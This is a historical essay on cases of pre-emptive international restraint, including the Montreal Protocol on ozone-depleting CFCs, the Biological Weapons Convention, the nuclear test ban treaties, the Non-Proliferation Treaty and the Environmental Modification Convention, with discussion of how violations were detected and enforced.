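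## The Montreal Protocol: acting on a forecast while damage was being measured

In June 1974, four weeks before Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to pause their experiments, two chemists in California, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer. Millions of homes already had refrigerators and spray cans containing these gases. Governments took thirteen years to agree on cuts, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. By then, British scientists had found that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, so whether the protocol came before harm occurred depends on what counts as harm.

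CFCs are dual-use only in the broad sense. Engineers adopted them because older refrigerants were flammable or poisonous. Armed forces also used CFCs and the related halons, but not as weapons, so no government had to fear that a rival would gain a decisive military advantage by keeping them.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. In the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, it absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they survive the slow drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone in a two-step cycle:

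Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The damage happens much faster over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, which allows clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Rowland and Molina had predicted a gradual thinning of the ozone layer and did not foresee a hole over the South Pole.

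### From hypothesis to phase-out

| Date | Action or finding | Evidence of damage at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Rowland and Molina publish their hypothesis | Theory only |
| March 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | Theory only |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention | Theory only |
| May 1985 | British scientists report severe ozone loss over Antarctica | Measured loss, cause disputed |
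| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol | Measured loss, cause still disputed |
| March 1988 | An international panel organized by NASA blames CFCs | Measured loss, cause established |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC production | Measured loss, cause established |

The 1974 warning caused alarm because researchers had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer. According to a 1971 estimate, losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 extra cases a year. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before the government acted. The 1978 ban then reduced American aerosol production by nearly 95%. Neither step required much sacrifice, since people could easily do without spray cans or buy ones with a different propellant.

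European governments refused to follow because they thought the science was too speculative to justify the cost. Britain, which earned foreign currency from CFC exports, listened closely to its main CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). American policy also stalled after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols, which would have cost the United States almost nothing because it already had such a ban. When American officials warned in 1985 that the ozone layer might collapse suddenly, European leaders accused them of scaremongering.

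The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985, reflected this deadlock. It committed governments to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but did not limit any chemical. Eight weeks later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since 1957.

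Serious negotiations on cutting CFCs began in December 1986. The United States proposed a 95% reduction and the European Community wanted a freeze, so they settled on 50%. The Protocol of 16 September 1987 required richer countries to make this cut by 1998 and to freeze the three main halons from 1992.

### Was the Protocol early or late?

The Protocol was pre-emptive if harm means skin cancer, cataracts and damaged crops. The US Environmental Protection Agency had projected that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million skin cancer deaths among Americans by 2165. Governments acted long before anything on that scale could happen. Some extra cancers have probably occurred, because the ozone layer thinned slightly over populated regions, but doctors cannot tell them apart from cancers caused by ordinary sunlight.

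The Protocol was not pre-emptive if the relevant harm is damage to the ozone layer itself. Farman's paper appeared 28 months before governments adopted the agreement, and the damage he measured had begun years earlier.

Governments acted after the damage occurred but before scientists had firmly traced it to CFCs, so whether they acted before harm depends on which of those events is used as the starting point. Farman's team suspected chlorine, but in September 1987 other scientists still thought that natural winds or solar activity might explain the loss. NASA was flying research aircraft through the ozone hole while the diplomats met in Montreal, and it announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible about two weeks after the talks ended. The Ozone Trends Panel confirmed the link on 15 March 1988, one day after the US Senate had unanimously approved the Protocol.

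Participants in the talks and later researchers disagree about how much the hole influenced the outcome. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole was not the basis for the agreement. Existing models did not predict it and nobody could yet explain it, so negotiators relied on forecasts of global ozone loss. The policy researchers James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner concluded, in a passage Sunstein quotes, that the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics of the international negotiations".

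Benedick had an interest in presenting his treaty as an act of foresight, but the bargaining supports much of his account. European governments knew about the hole and still held out for a freeze in 1987. The 50% cut was a compromise, and its scientific support came from models that predicted little ozone loss after such a cut. On the other hand, DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest CFC producer, endorsed a freeze in 1986, after the hole was discovered, and cited precaution as its reason. The hole probably made politicians and companies more willing to reach an agreement, without determining its terms.

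The 1988 panel, which Sunstein also lists among the assessments that helped bring about the negotiations, reported six months after they had ended. It influenced later decisions instead. In 1990 the European Community supported a complete phase-out, and governments agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

The later agreements matter because chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under the cuts agreed in 1987. The Protocol was a largely pre-emptive agreement to slow the damage, and governments agreed to stop the damage only after scientists had shown its cause. The clearest case of pre-emptive restraint is therefore the American aerosol ban, which covered only one use in one country but took effect years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

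### Why the United States would have acted alone

The economist Scott Barrett reproduces the EPA's estimates of what the United States stood to gain, and Sunstein bases his explanation of the treaty on them. The money figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Countries carry out the Protocol together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
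| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If the United States had cut emissions alone, the benefits would have been about 65 times the cost, almost entirely from better health for Americans. But this would mainly have delayed ozone depletion. Other countries' emissions would have grown, and by 2100 the ozone layer would have been nearly as depleted as if the United States had done nothing. Joint cuts would have solved the problem and raised American benefits to 170 times the cost.

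The United States gained from cutting its emissions even if no other country did. Sunstein therefore concludes that the Protocol did not solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody cheated. The United States still wanted a treaty because cuts elsewhere would protect Americans too.

These estimates influenced the decision as well as explaining it afterwards. In 1987 the Office of Management and Budget resisted strong controls while the EPA supported them. Benedick described a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers as a major break in this dispute. The study found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either the industry's cost estimates or the EPA's. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of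 at least half and the virtual elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals.

The numbers are shaky because they depend on forecasts of cancer, chemical production and the value of lives more than a century ahead, and the EPA may have wanted the agreement to look attractive. A worldwide estimate that Sunstein adapts from a 1997 Canadian study gives 333,500 skin cancer deaths avoided by 2060, a small fraction of the EPA's figure for the United States alone. Much of the gap presumably arises because the EPA's estimate covers another century. But the costs were so low that unilateral action would still have paid if the benefits had been a tenth of the EPA's estimate.

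Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable. It also doesn't explain well why European governments opposed deep cuts until after 1987, since Europeans get skin cancer too. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone agreements whom Sunstein cites, gives most of the credit for the 50% cut to a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months. The favourable estimates strengthened those officials' case but did not produce the cut on their own.

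### How the producers came round

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to regulate or persuade. In the 1970s a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company supported an international freeze, though it still denied any imminent hazard. In March 1988, days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

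Sunstein finds the reasons for DuPont's change unclear. CFCs were not very profitable, and bad publicity was a growing concern. American companies had also made progress on substitutes and expected an advantage over foreign competitors in selling them. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed the replacements. DuPont was certainly thinking about competition, because it warned that production would move to countries outside the treaty unless many countries joined the phase-out.

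Regulation had helped create this commercial interest. The aerosol ban had already shrunk the American market for CFCs, so the companies had less to lose from a treaty and more reason to look for alternatives. They could then expect stricter international rules to create a worldwide market for those alternatives. By 1990 ICI also saw commercial opportunities in the phase-out it had once opposed.

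Many companies first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less, and then with HFCs, which do not damage it but do warm the climate. Governments agreed to reduce HFCs in 2016 under the Kigali Amendment to the Protocol. Throughout these changes, people did not have to give up refrigeration to protect the ozone layer.

### Keeping other countries in

CFCs do the same damage wherever people release them, so a treaty among rich countries could have failed if production moved elsewhere. Governments dealt with this risk in two ways.

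Members restricted trade with countries outside the Protocol. They could not buy controlled chemicals from non-members or, later, sell to them. A country that stayed out to make cheap CFCs would therefore lose most of its customers, and one that only used CFCs would lose most of its suppliers. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* argues that this removed the competitive advantage of not joining. According to an OECD analysis, the use of trade restrictions was novel.

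Governments also made joining cheaper for developing countries. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90% of CFCs. The 1987 text let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years before making cuts. In 1990 governments added a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, which suggests the money mattered. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that substitutes made ending CFC production such a good bargain that rich countries could afford these payments.

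In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett argues that a treaty has to restructure incentives so that states gain by cooperating. He counts the Montreal Protocol among the few environmental treaties that succeed and thinks most fail to change state behaviour appreciably, which makes Montreal an outlier. Its methods are also hard for other treaties to copy. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. Refusing to buy CFCs from a few holdouts was a much smaller threat, and so a more credible one.

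### The CFC-11 episode

Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) reports that every country has ratified the Protocol and that, according to the World Meteorological Organization, countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances. The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam.

Governments had reported almost no new CFC-11 production since 2010, so its concentration in the air should have kept falling at a steady or increasing rate. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews with Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11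 because it was cheaper.

In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their level before the increase.

Foam manufacturers had an incentive to defect from the Protocol because they saved money by using a banned chemical while the damage fell on everyone else. Sunstein's earlier statement that there was "no incentive to defect" may still have been true of governments. The treaty's verification had an unusual strength, because the gas could be detected in the air even though official reports recorded almost no production. Detection still took about six years, and scientists could not locate all the new emissions because few monitoring stations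 were close enough to the possible sources. In September 2026 the WMO warned that its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing as the monitoring network shrank, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

Another source of emissions is legal. The Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw materials, known as feedstocks, because governments assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates typical leakage at 3.6% and reports that production was rising. It projects that, if nothing changes, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than it otherwise would. Susan Solomon, a co-author who helped explain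 the ozone hole in the 1980s, called feedstocks "a bug in the system" in an MIT news release.

### Recovery

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery takes this long because some CFCs stay in the air for a century or more. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

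The hole's size in any single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, by the measure in the WMO (2026) bulletin. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring and covered 27.1 million square kilometres at its peak. NOAA attributes the difference to an unusually powerful polar vortex and calculates that the 2026 hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 level.

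Few cases of restraint allow this kind of calculation. Atmospheric scientists can work out what a given amount of chlorine would have done to the ozone layer, whereas historians can only guess whether anyone would have used blinding lasers without a ban. It is harder to say how much of the reduction in chlorine was due to the treaty. Many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than the Protocol required, and Sunstein thinks some would have made cuts without it. But he acknowledges that the Protocol may have prompted some of these early cuts, because the meetings spread information, the rules pushed companies to develop new technology, and large early cuts had symbolic value at home and abroad.

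## Biological weapons and nuclear tests: limits agreed after the first harm

Governments agreed to ban biological weapons and nuclear testing only after people had died, though advocates of early restraint often cite both bans as examples. Japan spread disease in China about thirty years before the Biological Weapons Convention, and an American bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat nine years before the first test ban treaty. As with the ozone layer, governments acted after the first damage but before the worst they feared.

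### An early ban on germ warfare

Governments first prohibited biological warfare in the Geneva Protocol of June 1925. They had met to regulate the international arms trade, but during the conference they took up a ban on poison gas, and Poland persuaded them to add "bacteriological methods of warfare". The ban came after German agents in the First World War had infected horses and mules that the Allies were buying for their armies, but before any modern army had used germs against people.

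The Protocol was also weak. It banned the use of biological weapons but allowed states to develop and stockpile them. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they had promised only not to use them first. Japan signed but did not ratify until 1970.

In the 1930s the Japanese army built a biological weapons programme in occupied Manchuria under Shiro Ishii, an army doctor. The Protocol reportedly encouraged Ishii because he reasoned that governments would not have banned a weapon that did not work. His Unit 731 killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments, and Japanese forces spread disease in several parts of China, mostly between 1940 and 1942. Estimates of deaths from these attacks range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, because nobody can reliably separate deliberate infections from wartime epidemics.

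A Soviet court tried twelve Japanese soldiers and officials in 1949 and published much of the evidence. The United States, which had given Ishii and his colleagues immunity in return for their data, dismissed the trial as propaganda. The harm had therefore been demonstrated by 1949, more than two decades before the Convention.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence, without waiting for any other country to make the same promise. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

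Nixon's advisers thought that American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Germs act slowly and their effects depend on the weather, so commanders had little use for them on a battlefield. American research might also show poorer countries how to threaten the United States with a weapon they could afford. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, made this argument to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague.

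Nixon also had political reasons. Thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah in 1968 after a nerve gas trial, and protesters objected to the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Renouncing biological weapons allowed him to answer some of this criticism and still keep chemical weapons.

The American decision to give up biological weapons fits the view that states give up what they do not want, although American trials in the 1960s had suggested that these weapons could cause casualties over large areas. The army already had nuclear weapons that could do this more predictably. A country without nuclear weapons would have weighed the choice differently, which is why American officials worried about other countries copying their biological weapons.

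### What the 1972 Convention bans

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in 1968, because governments were not ready to give up chemical ones. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975, and now has 189 parties, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026).

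The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also renounce weapons and equipment for delivering them. Because the rule depends on purpose, it covers germs engineered after 1972. It also makes violations hard to prove, since a culture that would be illegal in a weapons plant can be legal in a vaccine laboratory. The convention does not forbid research, and the ban on use is in the Geneva Protocol instead.

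The Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

Inspections would have been difficult anyway. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a similar problem in Germany after the First World War, when Allied inspectors tried to separate general machinery from machinery for making weapons. Many machines could serve both purposes, and one German firm produced artillery under the cover of railway work.

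### The Soviet violation

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme just as it joined the Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organization, to hide much of the work. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom had attended the Asilomar conference. Soviet officials may have believed the Americans were cheating too.

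In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for more than a decade about whether to believe it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Britain, Russia and the United States then arranged visits to one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

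Scharre and Lamberth count the ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, while acknowledging "some exceptions and violators". That is reasonable if success means that armies have not used the weapons in a major war since 1945, but much harder to defend if it means that the parties obeyed. One of the treaty's three sponsor governments ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for nearly all of the treaty's first two decades. The treaty played no part in exposing the programme, whose scale outsiders learned from a defector.

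The open American programme ended, and other governments that might have started one had a legal and moral reason not to. It is difficult to say how many would have tried otherwise. The argument that the Biological Weapons Convention had a large effect rests mostly on the bad reputation of biological weapons, which is older than the Convention.

### No inspectors, then or now

From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would fail to catch cheaters and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. That December they proposed ending the negotiations, and the conference reviewing the Convention broke up without agreement.

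The talks had other troubles. Daley also lists disputes over export controls, which some developing countries saw as a barrier to peaceful biotechnology.

That dispute continued at the August 2026 session of a working group on strengthening the Convention. Some states wanted easier access to biological materials and know-how, while others insisted on their right to refuse transfers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates made more progress on a body to review new science. They had five negotiating days left before a 2027 review conference to finish recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification.

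Governments accuse one another of violations but have no agreed way to settle these disputes. The United States says that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, which both deny. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused NATO of violating the Convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world, without giving documented evidence. Russia made similar accusations about laboratories in Ukraine in 2022. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* reports that the UN Security Council rejected Russia's call for an investigation that November. In September 2026 Russian officials were still complaining that nobody had answered their questions.

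### Castle Bravo

Nuclear tests exposed people to radiation starting with the first one, in New Mexico in July 1945. Tina Cordova, who campaigns for families who lived nearby, told the United Nations that nobody had warned them before or after the test, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Doctors find it hard to tie any one cancer in those families to the test, but a later test, Castle Bravo, clearly caused injuries.

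On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was the largest American test ever, equivalent to about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The designers had expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. The weather made the harm worse. Forecasters had downgraded the outlook to "unfavorable" around midnight, but the task force moved its ships 50 miles further out and went ahead. According to *The Bravo Accident*, 239 Marshallese, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen received significant fallout.

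Many people on Rongelap Atoll mistook the falling powder for snow, and some played in it and ate it, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The Americans evacuated them, and the atoll became uninhabitable. All 23 men on the fishing boat *Lucky Dragon* developed acute radiation sickness, according to the medical case report *Management Considerations for Tooth Extraction in a 70-Year-Old Survivor*. One died on the 207th day, though American officials blamed hepatitis.

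Injuries that developed slowly took decades to count. Between 1993 and 1997, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues screened 3,709 Marshallese born before the Bravo test and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007). According to the National Security Archive, the US National Cancer Institute has estimated that fallout may account for as much as 1.6% of all cancers among Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970. For the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae, the estimate is 55%.

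### Fallout in milk and teeth

The Bravo test made nuclear testing an international issue. In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests. Scientists had found traces of the fallout as far away as Europe, and they began to measure how it got into food. Strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions, behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on grass that cows eat, and children who drink the milk absorb it into their bones and teeth.

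In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. The first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born during the early 1950s.

The teeth showed that children had been exposed to fallout, but not that it had injured them. Nobody could attribute a particular St Louis child's cancer to fallout, and the expected increase in risk for each child was small. But parents could now see that a bomb in Nevada or the Pacific put radioactive material into their own kitchens. President John F. Kennedy spoke of bone cancer and leukaemia in children when he presented the test ban to Americans in July 1963.

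### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests, and the United States and Britain said they would stop that autumn if the Soviets did too. All three hurried to finish their experiments first. There were 116 tests worldwide in 1958, more than twice as many as the year before. After two last Soviet tests in early November, none of the three tested for almost three years.

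The countries that halted nuclear testing had each promised to do so, but they had not signed a treaty. President Dwight Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound but would give notice before resuming tests. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. During the halt, scientists at Los Alamos ran experiments with very small nuclear yields, which the US government did not count as tests.

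At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. It must have prepared for these tests during the moratorium. The United States was less prepared, but resumed testing underground within two weeks and in the atmosphere in April 1962. The nuclear powers exploded 178 devices in 1962, the most in any year.

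The halt in nuclear testing kept radioactive material out of the air while it lasted. But countries rushed to test before it began and tested heavily after it ended, which cancelled much of the benefit. The country that broke the halt first also gained a head start.

### The 1963 treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both superpowers keener to reach a deal. They were already negotiating a ban on all tests, and one of their main disagreements was over inspections, because instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley recalls that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. He argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept and were not based on seismology.

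On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty forbids underground tests only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Each side could detect explosions in the open from a distance, so leaving out other underground tests meant the treaty needed no inspectors, and the final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks.

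The counts below come from yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) and the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. They exclude the bombs dropped on Japan and include the few underwater tests with the atmospheric ones.

| Period | American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere | French and Chinese tests in the atmosphere | Underground tests by all countries |
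|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–58 | 276 | 0 | 22 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1961–63 | 179 | 1 | 119 |
| 1964–96 | 0 | 69 | 1,377 |
| Since 1997 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The three original parties conducted 455 tests in the open before the treaty and none after it. France and China refused to join and continued testing in the open until 1974 and 1980, respectively. One possible violation by another country came in 1979, when an American satellite recorded a flash between Africa and Antarctica. The Arms Control Association cites strong evidence that Israel had tested a bomb with South African help. Both countries were parties to the treaty.

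The arms race continued through underground testing. From 1964 the three original parties set off 1,199 more explosions, about twice as many as in all the years before. The treaty was mainly a public health measure, and even that protection was incomplete because underground tests can vent radioactive debris, as the United Nations notes.

To some extent, the United States gave up only testing it no longer needed, since it had already conducted 57 of its 96 tests in 1962 underground. The Soviet Union gave up more. It had conducted only one of its 79 tests that year underground, so its military clearly had to change how it tested. Soviet tests fell to none in 1963 and nine in 1964, though the treaty does not explain the whole drop because the 1962 figure was unusually high.

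The effect on people's exposure is also visible in milk, where strontium-90 levels peaked at about the time of the treaty and then fell. Governments may still have acted too late to avoid a large toll. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated in 1991 that fallout from atmospheric tests would eventually cause about 2.4 million cancer deaths, spread over a very long time. The estimate depends on the common assumption that even tiny doses raise the risk of cancer in proportion, which nobody can check directly. Even if that assumption is wrong, further years of testing at the 1962 rate would have increased the total.

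### A comprehensive ban that is not in force

Governments did not agree to ban underground tests until 1996. By then the Cold War had ended, and Russia and the United States had already stopped. France and China each finished a final series of tests a few months before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that September. A group of scientists had also spent two decades developing and trying out ways to monitor a ban.

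The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, for any purpose. Although 179 countries have ratified it, it is not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

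The comprehensive test ban has never entered into force, yet nobody has proved that any signatory has broken it. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed it, conducted all ten nuclear tests since 1996, the last of them in 2017. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union, a founding party, violated it on a huge scale.

The treaty does not fully explain this, because the main powers stopped testing before it opened for signature. The United States and Russia also had data from more than 1,700 earlier tests, and computer models that let them maintain old warheads without exploding them. The ban has probably mattered more by hindering countries with less testing experience, and by giving each power reason to expect trouble if it were the first to resume.

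### The accusations of 2026

In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. American officials accuse both countries of secret low-yield tests, which both deny.

In the most specific accusation, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion near Lop Nur, China's old test site, on 22 June 2020 (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Yeaw thinks China set it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, examined satellite images and found no conclusive evidence. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring system, said that the system had detected nothing consistent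 with a nuclear test, and that it can detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

A smaller test could therefore have escaped notice. On-site inspections could settle such questions, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the evidence on the 2020 event inconclusive and proposes voluntary measures at the old test sites in the meantime. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American researchers trying to improve detection set off ordinary explosives underground to learn what a muffled nuclear test looks like.

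The threats have not yet led to an announced test. In March 2026 a senior State Department official told the Senate that the government had not decided what form a testing programme would take, but he did not rule out underground explosions, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). Russia says it will test only if another country does. Its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov has promised a "proportionate" response and said it would be too optimistic to exclude a return to testing, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports. Floyd told reporters in April that one country's test would lead to others, in a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped", according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The events of 1961 support his warning, since the United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

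### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets international inspectors check its civilian nuclear material. In return, the treaty provides for access to civilian nuclear technology and commits the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate disarmament. The treaty came long after Hiroshima and the failure of the Baruch Plan, but it could still prevent harm from the further spread of nuclear weapons.

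Its supporters note that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than was once predicted. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and others in that period predicted 25 to 30. Nine have them today. The other four are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The forecast of 25 nuclear states was only a guess at how many there would be without the treaty, so the difference between 25 and the present nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. If the true number without the treaty is 12, the treaty prevented three nuclear states, and forecasting error accounts for the other 13. If the true number is 20, the treaty prevented eleven.

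There are good reasons to think the forecasts were too high. They often counted countries that could build a bomb, many of which did not want one. Kennedy was also arguing for a test ban, so he had a reason to stress the danger. A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts, and some of the steps taken to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had nothing to do with the treaty. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for a bomb, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In 2026 the United States went to war with Iran, a member of the treaty, and Trump said the war was necessary to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

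India, Pakistan and Israel are three of the very few countries that never joined, and all three built the bomb. This could mean that membership restrains countries, or that countries that wanted the bomb stayed out. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, two political scientists, tried to adjust for the second possibility in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result is better evidence than the failed forecast, but it depends on how well a statistical model can account for what governments wanted.

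The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, worked on a bomb while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested one in 2006.

### Rainmaking over Laos

Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over Laos and parts of Vietnam to try to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. Journalists exposed the operation in 1971 and 1972, the Senate held hearings, and the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention, in December 1976, and it took effect in 1978.

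The Environmental Modification Convention forbids parties to manipulate natural processes as a weapon against one another if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season. The ban does not cover smaller effects. It also does not cover peaceful uses, so a country could spray particles into the stratosphere to cool the climate without violating it.

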